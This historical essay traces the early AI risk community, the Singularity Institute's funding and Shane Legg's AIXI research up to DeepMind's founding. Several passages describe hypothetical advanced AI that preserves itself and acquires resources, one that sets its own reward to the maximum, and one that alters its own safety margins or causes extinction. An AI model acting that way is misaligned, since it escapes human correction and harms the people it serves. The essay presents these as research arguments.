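# The early AI risk community and the founding of DeepMind

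## The people and ideas in place before 2010

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory, in London in 2010. Google bought the company in January 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain division in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. The founders meant to build a machine with general intelligence. A small circle of researchers, writers and donors who expected such a machine and feared it were among the first people to take this goal seriously. Legg himself had written about the danger. Two of the founders spoke at the circle's conference in August 2010, and Peter Thiel, a donor to its main institute, became their first large investor. People still disagree about whether the circle's support helped start the race it feared.

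### AGI, superintelligence and existential risk

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine able to do the range of intellectual tasks that people can do. The AI systems of the 2000s each did only one kind of task, such as playing chess or filtering spam, and researchers called them narrow AI. A superintelligence would be far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task.

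In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that machines far more intelligent than people would soon follow the first machine to surpass people at all intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, that first machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*), provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

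Two papers of the 2000s gave reasons to think advanced AI could be dangerous. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. A capable enough version would turn everything within reach into paperclips, including people, without any ill will. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to preserve itself and acquire resources, since both help with almost any goal. By these arguments, a superintelligence with the wrong goals was an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. A superintelligence might also help reduce other existential risks. Bostrom's announced question for a 2006 Stanford conference was whether it would, with nanotechnology in war as the example.

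Most AI researchers of the time avoided the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence". Researchers had been promising human-level machines since the 1950s, and the field had twice lost much of its funding when the promises failed, so those with careers to protect talked about specific tasks, such as recognising speech or steering a car. Some of those who did talk about AGI made matters worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist who knew them well, complained in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that people at AGI conferences respected only working code or a start-up about to produce it, and that a few had raised venture capital by promising returns in five years.

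The term "superintelligence" was also at a disadvantage because of the people and groups associated with it. The press release for that Stanford conference, which Yudkowsky (2006) posted as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, quoted the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that civilisation would be billions of times more intelligent by the 2040s. The sponsors included a student association for transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, did agree to speak, on how AI then compared with human skills in light of a recent race between driverless vehicles.

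### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. The circle used "Singularity" to mean the creation of superintelligence and the upheaval that would follow. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

MIRI's founders wanted to bring about superintelligence sooner, and MIRI now describes its original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". They assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral, so delay would only lead to more deaths. On its tax returns, however, the institute said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* traces this wording through 2006. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term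 for a superintelligence designed so that its goals stay good for people.

Yudkowsky stated both aims, to make advanced AI safe and to be the first to build it, in an announcement published in April 2001 by a nanotechnology group, the Foresight Institute (2001). The Singularity Institute was studying Friendly AI and had begun promoting it to other AI projects. Its long-term purpose was to design and teach a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself, which would become the first AI to surpass human beings. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, published two months later, was an attempt to describe the design features that would make such a machine benevolent.

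Yudkowsky dates his real change of mind to late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, so far as they were coherent at all, they would have killed everyone. He writes that he had noticed the problem of Friendly AI but kept going because he had not truly believed that failure was possible. He had thought that if humanity survived long enough, the Singularity would happen and would be too smart to go wrong. He had also built careful arguments for accepting the risk of going ahead in partial ignorance. He now dropped those arguments and resolved not to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe, which in practice meant admitting that he was not ready to write code.

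This is a recollection from six years later, in an essay meant to teach a lesson. Timelines Wiki describes a gradual change from 2000 to 2003, which fits the documents from 2001 better than a single moment of insight does.

Yudkowsky did not give up hope of building AGI. In May 2007 the institute restated its mission as developing "safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". That September it made Ben Goertzel, who was openly trying to build AGI, its director of research, and in 2008 it helped start his OpenCog project. Google's Summer of Code programme paid for eleven interns to work on OpenCog that summer. As late as October 2013, in a strategy discussion recorded by Open Philanthropy (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling AI friendliness on its own, and so "our mission: just go do it". That year's mission statement also kept open the option of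 implementing a smarter-than-human intelligence "as necessary".

Outsiders tended to hear about the other half of the mission, reducing the risk from AI. In June 2010 GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post by the charity evaluator, described the mission as lowering the risks from AI far more capable than humans. An appeal for donations on MIRI's blog earlier that year had offered "greater odds of a positive Singularity and lesser odds of human extinction". The two halves are compatible, because the institute hoped to lower the risk by making sure that the first superintelligence was a Friendly one. But the difference matters for what came later, because an organisation that wanted a safe AGI had no objection in principle to meeting, or recommending, another group that wanted one too.

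In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky pictured a Friendly AI as a superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background, and vanish when nobody needed it any longer. He added that he was not allowed to program this picture in directly, because it was only one person's idea.

### An early quarrel over the order of work

Legg commented on Yudkowsky's essay of 30 September 2008, two years before DeepMind was founded. Legg's research on machine superintelligence was already well advanced. He understood Yudkowsky's plan as first finding a very robust solution to Friendly AI and only then building a powerful AGI. He thought this was risky because someone working on friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who waited for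 the solution was unlikely to be the first to build one.

Another commenter replied that speed is worthless unless the plan leads to a good outcome, and that beating rival projects matters only if your own project would lead to a better one. The commenter accepted that thinking about AGI designs might teach something useful about safety, as long as safety remained the goal. Yudkowsky had already addressed the argument about rivals in the essay. He suspected that people who made it could vividly imagine a competitor's headline but could not imagine their own mistake killing six billion people.

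Nobody in this exchange doubted the danger. Much of the disagreement depended on a forecast of whether building advanced AI or making it friendly would be harder. If Legg was right that friendliness would take longer, a group that held back would have no say in the result unless it could persuade whoever was ahead. But even then, a faster group might not find the safety solution in time, and his critic had the stronger argument on that point.

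### A small world

In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community blog on rationality, decision theory and Friendly AI. Many of the institute's visiting fellows first came across the institute through the blog. From 2005 Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, an academic centre that studied existential risk and other questions about humanity's long-term prospects.

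All this was on a very small scale. The institute was spending around $500,000 a year and paying Yudkowsky about $80,000, according to notes from a February 2011 meeting with its staff (GiveWell, 2011). In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft. "Only a small group of scientists are aware of the central issues", said Tyler Emerson, then its executive director, in the announcement of *The Singularity Summit 2007*. The work had gained some recognition by the end of the decade. The third edition of the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, came out in December 2009 and was the first to mention Yudkowsky and Friendly AI.

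### Peter Thiel's support

Thiel had co-founded the payments company PayPal, which eBay bought for $1.5 billion in 2002, and ran a San Francisco hedge fund, Clarium Capital. He was supporting the institute by the winter of 2005–06, when he led a fundraising drive that matched donations up to $100,000. He joined its board of advisors on 13 February 2006.

The first Singularity Summit, a free one-day event at Stanford, took place three months later, with Bostrom, Kurzweil and Thrun announced as speakers. The programme listed Thiel as a speaker and as joint moderator with Emerson, and Clarium co-sponsored the event. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists Thiel, Kurzweil and the institute itself as founders of the conference. Thiel was also billed as master of ceremonies the following year, when tickets cost $50.

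In May 2007 the institute announced a larger drive, a $400,000 matching challenge backed by Thiel. The money was for research on what Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) described as safe, stable self-improving systems. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, a blog post from the same campaign, reproduces a donor's pledge of $200,000, plus $50,000 if other donors met half the challenge within 45 days. The donor was almost certainly Thiel, since the post calls the challenge "funded by Peter Thiel".

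The tax filings show a smaller sum than Thiel pledged. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a review of the filings by a LessWrong reader with no tie to the institute, reports $125,000 from him for 2007. Other donors may not have given enough to trigger the full match, or he may have paid part of it in another year. Either way, $125,000 is the safer figure for 2007, since the pledge shows only what he was willing to give.

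Even so, the institute relied on Thiel's money. In 2007, he and two other donors gave a combined $323,000, most of what it received from the public that year. In February 2011, its staff told GiveWell that Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 it received in the past year, or between a third and a half. MIRI's *Top Contributors* page lists a total of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation.

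For Thiel these were modest gifts. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Entrepreneur Gives $3.5-Million for Anti-Aging Research* (2006) reported that in September 2006 he had promised $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation for anti-ageing research. That was 28 times what he gave the institute in 2007. In *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, the institute quoted him as interested in a forum for serious research into how AI could be made "friendly to humans". He could pursue that interest in a good AGI by investing as well as by donating. By 2010 he had been close to the institute for more than four years, and a stranger with an AGI project might hope to reach him at its Summit.

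### Main events, 2000 to 2017

- **July 2000:** Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute.
- **2005:** The Future of Humanity Institute opens at Oxford.
- **May 2006:** Stanford hosts the first Singularity Summit.
- **February 2009:** Yudkowsky starts LessWrong.
- **14–15 August 2010:** Hassabis and Legg speak at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco.
- **November 2010:** Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind.
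- **December 2010 – January 2011:** Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, and Edwin Evans match donations to the Singularity Institute up to $125,000.
- **December 2012:** Singularity University, a separate organisation that Kurzweil co-founded, announces that it is buying the Summit.
- **January 2013:** The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI.
- **January 2014:** Google confirms that it is buying DeepMind.
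- **2014:** Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence*.
- **2015:** AI researchers and the risk community meet in Puerto Rico. Later in the year OpenAI starts up with the support of Elon Musk and Sam Altman.
- **March 2016:** DeepMind's program AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one.
- **2017:** A conference at Asilomar in California produces a set of AI principles, and the funder Open Philanthropy grants $30 million to OpenAI.

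## Shane Legg's research on machine superintelligence, 1999 to 2008

Legg had just finished a doctorate on the mathematics of extremely intelligent machines when he criticised Yudkowsky's plan in 2008. A New Zealander, he wrote his master's thesis at the University of Auckland on Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction, according to Wikipedia's *Shane Legg*. He then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies. In 2003 he went back to university, according to *Machine super intelligence 31st October* (2009), a notice for one of his public talks.

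Legg did his research under Marcus Hutter at IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano, Switzerland. In the late 1990s Hutter had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer can run. Few academics knew of it. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), Legg wrote that AIXI had nevertheless "captured the imagination" of people interested in AGI, though many of them misunderstood it. He thanked the Swiss National Science Foundation for its money, since many funders would not support such speculative research.

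### Prediction by simplicity

AIXI needs a way to choose between explanations that fit the same facts. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrated the problem with a typical question from an intelligence test: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Nearly everyone answers 10, because the numbers go up by two. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58. People prefer 10 because its rule is simpler, and the principle of preferring simpler explanations is called Occam's razor.

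In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff expressed this principle mathematically by treating each possible explanation as a computer program. The complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A long string of coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string can produce it.

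Before seeing any data, the predictor gives an explanation with complexity K a weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. It then compares the explanations with the data, lowers the weight of those that fit badly, and averages the forecasts of the rest. This method provably learns quickly to predict any sequence whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

### How AIXI chooses an action

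Solomonoff's predictor makes forecasts that have no effect on what happens next. This is enough for predicting the movements of the planets but not for playing chess. Hutter extended the theory to an agent that also acts.

At each turn, the agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Nobody tells it the rules, so it has to learn what to do from the rewards, much as a dog learns a trick from treats.

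In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If the coins favour heads strongly enough, the best guess is two, and a good agent will notice this after several rounds and change its guess.

AIXI makes each choice in four steps:

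1. It keeps a complete record of its past actions, observations and rewards.
2. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate. Each gets a weight of 2^(−K), multiplied by the probability that this environment would have produced the record so far. An environment that could not have produced the record gets a weight of zero.
3. For each action it could take now, it works out what each environment might send back, what its own best reply would be, and so on into the future. It then averages the expected reward over all the environments, according to their weights.
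4. It takes the action with the highest average, adds the result to its record and starts again.

Hutter proved that AIXI's performance approaches the best possible in every environment where a general-purpose agent can achieve this. The condition is necessary because in some environments an early mistake permanently limits performance, and no agent can learn the rules in time to avoid it. He also proved that no other agent can do at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Legg therefore took AIXI as a theoretical model of a superintelligent machine. However, AIXI needs infinite computing power, and Legg acknowledged that nobody had yet turned the theory into a practical algorithm that mainstream researchers used.

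### The universal intelligence measure

If AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible, the same mathematics might give every other agent a score. Legg and Hutter collected dozens of definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers. They condensed these into one of their own, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

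The symbols have these meanings:

- **π** is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- **μ** is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen reference computer.
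- **Σ** means that the terms are summed over all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **Υ** (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The limit on total reward makes it possible to compare agents that earn their rewards at different times. One agent may quickly settle for a decent reward, while another explores for a long time and then does better for ever. A common way to compare them is to reduce the value of later rewards by a fixed percentage each round, but the choice of percentage then determines how far ahead an agent has reason to plan. At 5 per cent, it has little reason to plan more than about twenty rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter did not want a definition of intelligence to depend on such an arbitrary number. With a limit on the total, each environment determines how its rewards are spread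 over time.

### A worked example

In two very simple games, an agent presses either an up or a down button each round. A win scores 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on, so an agent that wins every round scores 1 in total.

In the game "Up", pressing up always wins. In the game "Alternate", the agent wins the first round whichever button it presses, and wins each later round by pressing a different button from the previous round. Suppose that the shortest program for Up is 3 bits long and the shortest for Alternate is 5 bits. Real programs would be longer, but only the difference in length affects the ranking. Up then has a weight of 2^(−3), or 1/8, and Alternate has a weight of 2^(−5), or 1/32.

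The first agent always presses up. It collects 1 in Up and 1/2 in Alternate, where it wins only the first round. Its score over the two games is 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 1/2, or about 0.141.

The second agent presses up, down, up, down forever. It collects 1 in Alternate. In Up it wins every other round, for a reward of 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 and so on, or 2/3. Its score is 1/8 × 2/3 + 1/32 × 1, or about 0.115. It collects more reward than the first agent over the two games, 1.67 against 1.5, but scores lower because the simpler game counts four times as much.

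Neither of these agents learns anything. A third agent could learn which game it is playing by pressing up twice. If the second press wins, the game is Up and the agent keeps pressing up. If it loses, the game is Alternate and the agent starts to alternate. This agent loses only one round of Alternate and none of Up.

| Agent | Reward in Up (weight 1/8) | Reward in Alternate (weight 1/32) | Score |
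|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses up | 1 | 1/2 | 0.141 |
| Always alternates | 2/3 | 1 | 0.115 |
| Presses up twice, then adapts | 1 | 3/4 | 0.148 |

No agent can score higher than the third in these two games, and AIXI would play the same way if they were the only possible environments. It would act on the simpler explanation first and drop it if the expected reward didn't come.

The full measure adds up an agent's scores across infinitely many environments, but Legg and Hutter could still rank some agents by reasoning about them. An agent that acts at random scores very low. So does Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level, because it can do nothing else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards beats both. It scores higher still if it remembers more of the past or plans a step ahead, and AIXI scores highest. Legg and Hutter were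 unsure how people would score, because the human brain is so specialised for information from human senses that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

### Why nobody can compute K

The obvious way to find the shortest program for a string is to run every program, shortest first, until one of them prints it. But some programs run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them, so the search could get stuck on a short program that never finishes.

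A second argument shows that no cleverer method exists either. Suppose a program could compute K for every string. A slightly longer program, perhaps only a few thousand bits long, could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But that string's complexity would then be a few thousand bits at most, because a program of that length prints it. This is a contradiction, so no program can compute K for every string.

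Researchers can still find upper limits on K, because K is never greater than the length of a program that prints the string. But no method can calculate K exactly for every string, so nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly either.

Legg and Hutter replied that they had set out to define intelligence, not to test it. Mathematicians similarly define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although no set of tests can rule out every pattern. For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggested trying an agent on a large sample of environments and replacing K with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. Legg presented a test of this kind in 2010.

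### Objections to the measure

According to Legg and Hutter, people most often responded that an equation for intelligence was obviously wrong. One critic would not explain why, even when one of the two researchers chased him out of a conference centre and down the street to ask. Others had more specific complaints.

A serious problem is the choice of reference computer. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, and a different computer might need 5 bits for Up and 3 for Alternate. The agent that always alternates would then score about 0.146 and the agent that always presses up about 0.094, which reverses their ranking. Legg and Hutter accepted that the choice of computer can change how agents rank. They expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents, provided that the reference computer was simple, but they gave no proof and admitted that nobody had found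 an elegant solution. Their claim that the measure depends on nothing subjective is therefore too strong.

Other researchers objected that real intelligence means doing well with limited time and computing power. Kurzweil had defined it as making the best use of limited resources, and the AI researcher Pei Wang had a similar definition. Legg and Hutter answered that a rat as clever as a person would not count as cleverer than a person just because its brain was smaller. For the same reason, they were willing to call a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which looks up every answer in a gigantic table, intelligent if it performed well everywhere.

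This position is consistent, but it makes the measure less useful to anyone who wants to build AI. AIXI would already solve the problem if computing power were unlimited. The hard part is achieving intelligence with limited computing power, as Legg and Hutter recognised when they said that a key goal of the field was to get the most intelligence per unit of computation.

The measure gives simple environments more weight than complex ones, so the "no free lunch" theorem, which some critics cited, does not apply. That theorem states that no method beats any other when averaged equally over all possible problems.

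The last objection was that the real world does not provide rewards. Legg and Hutter agreed that pain and pleasure arise inside a person, so perhaps the reward should come from within the agent. But an agent that controlled its own reward could set it to the maximum and do nothing else, which they compared to a person taking drugs. They thought the accurate solution was a separate system that judges the state of the world and rewards the agent, but for simplicity they made this system part of the environment.

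That choice leaves out the question of what goals the machine should have, which worried Yudkowsky. The formula weights success equally for any two goals whose environments are equally complex. An agent rewarded for making paperclips, like the one Bostrom had imagined, can have a very high universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter's scale measures how capable a machine is, and a high score is no evidence that the machine is safe.

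### The limits of computable prediction

Since no computer can run AIXI or Solomonoff's predictor, Legg looked for the best a real program could do. He published the main results in the 2006 conference paper *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* and expanded them in his thesis.

Researchers already knew that no program can learn to predict every sequence that a computer can generate. For any predictor, someone can write a second program that runs the predictor and prints the opposite of each bit it predicts, so the predictor is wrong every time.

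The second program is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions. So a predictor 1,000 bits long always fails on some sequence with a complexity only slightly above 1,000 bits. A predictor that handles every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. No short, elegant program can predict every sequence of moderate complexity, however much time and data it has.

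Powerful predictors exist, but Legg showed that mathematicians cannot identify one by proof beyond a moderate level of complexity. This limit is related to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent system of mathematics rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Suppose such a system could prove, for arbitrarily high levels of complexity, that a particular program predicts everything up to that level. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one for a very high level, and print the predictor named in it. That predictor would then have a short description, which contradicts the result that powerful predictors are complex.

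The blogger Artir, in *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* (2016), concluded from this that the first superintelligence would probably appear by luck rather than careful design. The theorem does not establish this, because it covers only predictors that must handle every sequence up to some complexity, including sequences that take enormous computation to generate. Legg pointed out that excluding these sequences, even with a generous limit on computing time, removes many of the difficulties. He advised researchers to aim for programs that efficiently predict the less demanding sequences, although he did not know how best to define those sequences.

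### Whether anyone could prove an AI friendly

Around 2006, Legg also sketched a mathematical argument on his blog that it was impossible to prove an AI friendly. This would have been a problem for Yudkowsky's plan, but the argument failed. Artir, who agreed with its conclusion, wrote ten years later that the sketch "wasn't solid".

A commenter on Artir's post reconstructed the reasoning. A proof that an AI is both powerful and safe would also prove that it is powerful. If Gödel's theorem rules out proving that an AI is powerful, it also rules out proving that it is both powerful and safe.

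The same reader saw a way around this. A mathematician could assume the machine is powerful and prove only that such a machine is safe, which the argument does not rule out. The reader also doubted that anyone needed a proof, since people use laptops without a mathematical guarantee that the battery will not catch fire, and thought that similar confidence in an AGI would already be a great achievement.

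Artir was less hopeful about the kind of confidence engineers ordinarily rely on. Engineers make a bridge safe by designing it for one and a half times the expected load, but a superintelligence might be able to change the part of itself that the safety margin depends on. This is a good reason to want stronger assurance for a machine that can rewrite itself, but it doesn't repair Legg's argument.

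In 2008, Legg forecast that friendliness would take longer than AGI. This forecast did not depend on the failed proof, because it could be true even if a proof of friendliness was possible.

### What Legg wrote about danger in 2008

Lugano's informatics faculty accepted the thesis on 17 June 2008. Most of it is mathematics, but in the final chapter Legg asked whether superintelligent machines were possible, how people might build them and whether they should. He called the subject "almost taboo" among researchers and said he had chosen a provocative title on purpose. He argued that nobody could rule out such machines, though he did not try to prove that they would come. He said even a small chance was worth serious thought because the consequences would be immense.

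Legg compared computers with the brain to argue that superintelligent machines were possible. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time could fill a room and use 10 megawatts. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres per second, and Legg calculated that wires on a chip carried them four million times faster. A machine could also copy knowledge directly from another machine instead of needing years of education. These figures show that physics allows something better than the brain, but Legg acknowledged that they do not show people can design it.

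Legg described three ways to build a superintelligent machine. The first was to scale AIXI down until a computer could run it, but no attempt, including his own, had come close to the theory's power.

The second was to copy the brain. Legg thought this less hopeless than it sounded, because the neocortex, the part that handles language, planning and the senses, has much the same six-layered structure throughout. When researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the hearing area, that area learned to process vision. A single learning method might therefore explain much of human intelligence. Computers were also approaching the brain's power, roughly estimated at 10^16 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer had reached 10^15. If the estimate was a hundred times too low, Legg expected a powerful enough machine in about ten years.

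The third way was artificial evolution, in which a computer generates many candidate agents, keeps the best and varies them. The universal intelligence measure could help select the best agents by testing them first on very easy problems and then adding harder ones. Legg thought computing power was perhaps the biggest obstacle, and suggested that volunteers around the world might donate time on their computers.

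He gave no odds for any of these routes in the thesis, though he put dates and probabilities on AGI elsewhere.

The discussion of danger takes up less than three pages. Legg expected that soon after somebody credibly demonstrated general intelligence in a machine, somebody would build a much larger and more powerful one. He then quoted Good's passage on the intelligence explosion, but left out Good's condition that the machine be docile.

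Legg argued that people dominate the earth through intelligence, so it was hard to imagine what would happen if something surpassed them. The result could be unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". He noted that moral ideas develop slowly, and that people had argued for centuries over principles as basic as racial equality. So if society waited until intelligent machines were obviously close, it would be too late to discuss the issues properly.

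Legg called the Singularity Institute perhaps the leading organisation working on safe AI. He listed speakers at its 2007 Summit, including Thiel and Google's director of research, Peter Norvig, as evidence that serious people were taking notice. He also noted that Yudkowsky had not published any of his writings in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal. The institute's list of core readings included one of Hutter's papers on AIXI, and Nick Hay, a doctoral student with ties to the institute, was studying whether the theory could help make intelligent machines safe. Legg hoped his own introduction to AIXI would bring more people into such work.

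Legg ended with Lord Acton's remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely, which he thought might be too pessimistic. In his view "power amplifies intention", and careful preparation might prevent disaster and bring about an age of great prosperity.

The thesis is good evidence that Legg took the danger seriously before he helped to found a company to build AGI. Unlike Omohundro and Bostrom, however, he did not explain how things might go wrong, and his phrase about intention fits the misuse of a machine better than it fits either of their arguments. He asked for preparation alongside the research and did not suggest that anyone should slow down. He would put a similar view to Yudkowsky that September.

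After his doctorate, Legg received a postdoctoral grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation. He also won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to *Machine super intelligence 31st October*, a notice from October 2009. A group within the early AI risk community had therefore given money to one of DeepMind's founders at least a year before the company existed.

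## How the founders met in London and decided on a company, 2009 to 2010

After his doctorate in Switzerland, Legg moved to London for a research post at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. Demis Hassabis joined the unit in 2009, just after finishing a doctorate on the neuroscience of memory. Within about a year they were looking for money to build AGI. Legg was the one with ties to the AI risk community, so how much that community influenced DeepMind depends partly on how much of this plan Hassabis already had when he met Legg.

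### How early Hassabis aimed at AGI

Hassabis grew up in north London, where his father ran a toy shop. He learned chess at four and by thirteen was the second-best player in the world for his age. As a teenager he programmed *Theme Park*, a video game about running an amusement park, which sold millions of copies. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who published a biography of Hassabis in 2026, told this part of the story at a Council on Foreign Relations event in the *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. Hassabis's boss offered him a cheque worth more than a million dollars in today's money to stay in the games business. He turned it down to study computer science at Cambridge.

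There, in 1994, he read *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about minds and formal systems. According to UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine*, he concluded that first-order logic, a standard formal language for stating facts and rules, could not be enough on its own to build intelligence.

Charles Matthews, who taught Hassabis the board game Go at Cambridge, told the journalist Hal Hodson in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis, at twenty, thought certain things had to be in place before he could go into AI "at the level he wanted to". In the summer of 1997, soon after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Hassabis told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player.

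These recollections are good evidence of an early and serious ambition in AI, but weaker evidence that the ambition was AGI, since a program that plays Go is narrow AI and Matthews's phrase could fit many plans. The story about Hofstadter's book comes closer to general intelligence, but a student can doubt that logic explains the mind without intending to build a mind.

In 1998 Hassabis founded a games studio, Elixir. Its main project, *Republic: The Revolution*, was a political simulation meant to have hundreds of characters, each with a personality. Computers of the time could not run it, so Elixir released a smaller version, which got lukewarm reviews. Hassabis closed the studio in April 2005. Mallaby thinks the company failed because Hassabis demanded too much of his engineers. Matthews believes Hassabis founded it simply to learn how to manage people, but that is hard to believe because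 the studio lasted seven years and tried to make the most elaborate game on the market.

Hassabis began his doctorate at University College London the same year. Accounts of Mallaby's book disagree about why. The Council on Foreign Relations' publicity page for the book, *The Infinity Machine*, presents the doctorate as a step towards AGI. A sceptical review in The Critic says Mallaby assures readers that superintelligence had been Hassabis's lifelong goal. Millicosm's *Book Review*, however, describes AGI as a new ambition that Hassabis had formed by the end of the doctorate.

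All of these accounts date from after DeepMind's success, when a lifelong plan made a better story, and Mallaby's rests partly on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis. The cautious reading is that Hassabis had wanted to do ambitious work in AI since the 1990s and had settled on AGI by about 2009. If the latest of these dates is right, he settled on AGI around the time he met Legg, who may have helped sharpen the goal, though nobody credits Legg with turning him towards AI.

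### Legg's Halloween lecture

Mallaby's biography says that the two men bonded over a 2009 lecture in which Legg warned that superintelligent machines might subjugate or destroy people. TBPN Digest's (2026) summary of an interview with Mallaby says they first met at "an AI safety lecture". Hodson writes only that they met at University College London. The versions are compatible if the two already knew each other as colleagues and the lecture gave them something to talk about. TBPN Digest was repeating Mallaby, so it does not independently confirm his account.

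The lecture was probably "Machine Super Intelligence", which Legg gave to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London on the afternoon of 31 October 2009. UKH+, a transhumanist group, hosted it. Two days later the chairman, David Wood, published *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (2009), which described a talk of 43 slides, mostly about how to build intelligent machines.

The first 30 or so slides took around 100 minutes. Among other things, Legg presented MC-AIXI, a simplified version of AIXI that a real computer could run. It started with no built-in strategy and had learned to solve small mazes and play noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors and a simple form of Pac-Man. Researchers were teaching it draughts and planned to try chess next. Legg then turned to neural networks and how brains learn from reward.

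He kept the warning for the last slide, which he called "the Halloween Scenario". It began with three assumptions about the early 2020s:

1. Desktop computers would commonly run at a petaflop, or 10^15 operations per second, the speed of the fastest supercomputer in 2008.
2. Researchers would have powerful algorithms that explained and reproduced deep belief networks, a type of neural network with many layers.
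3. Neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Legg had asked several of them whether this would happen before 2020, and they typically said that it would happen well before then.

If all this came true, many research groups would be working on AGI modelled on the brain. Some would get promising results and gain access to the largest supercomputers, which Legg expected to run at an exaflop, a thousand times faster than the desktops. A program that was almost as intelligent as a person when run on a desktop would suddenly have a thousand times the computing power. Wood wrote that superintelligence might then appear, with results that "might be completely unpredictable". The slide ended with the problem that there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI.

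In the lecture, Legg combined two forecasts he had made separately in 2008, in his thesis and in his comment to Yudkowsky, and gave them a date.

Wood's report therefore supports the gist of Mallaby's story, but Wood mentions the danger of a catastrophic "super-intelligence explosion", not of machines subjugating people. "AI safety lecture" also overstates the focus on safety, since the talk was two hours of mostly technical material with a frightening last slide. However, the list of topics Legg announced in advance did end with the question of whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea. Wood names nobody in the audience, so his report doesn't establish whether Hassabis was there.

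People concerned about AI risk noticed the lecture within a week. Two posts on the blog Accelerating Future linked to Wood's summary, and one said Legg had described "the imminent danger".

Wood considered two responses. The first was to move researchers from other kinds of AGI into Friendly AI, which he thought would be very difficult because independent groups were at work in many countries. The second was to look for reasons to think that AGI would take longer, which he thought reckless. One of his readers doubted that anyone could work out Friendly AI before understanding AGI, by which time it might be too late. Neither Wood nor his readers proposed that someone worried about the danger should start a research group like those in the scenario, which is what Legg did about a year later.

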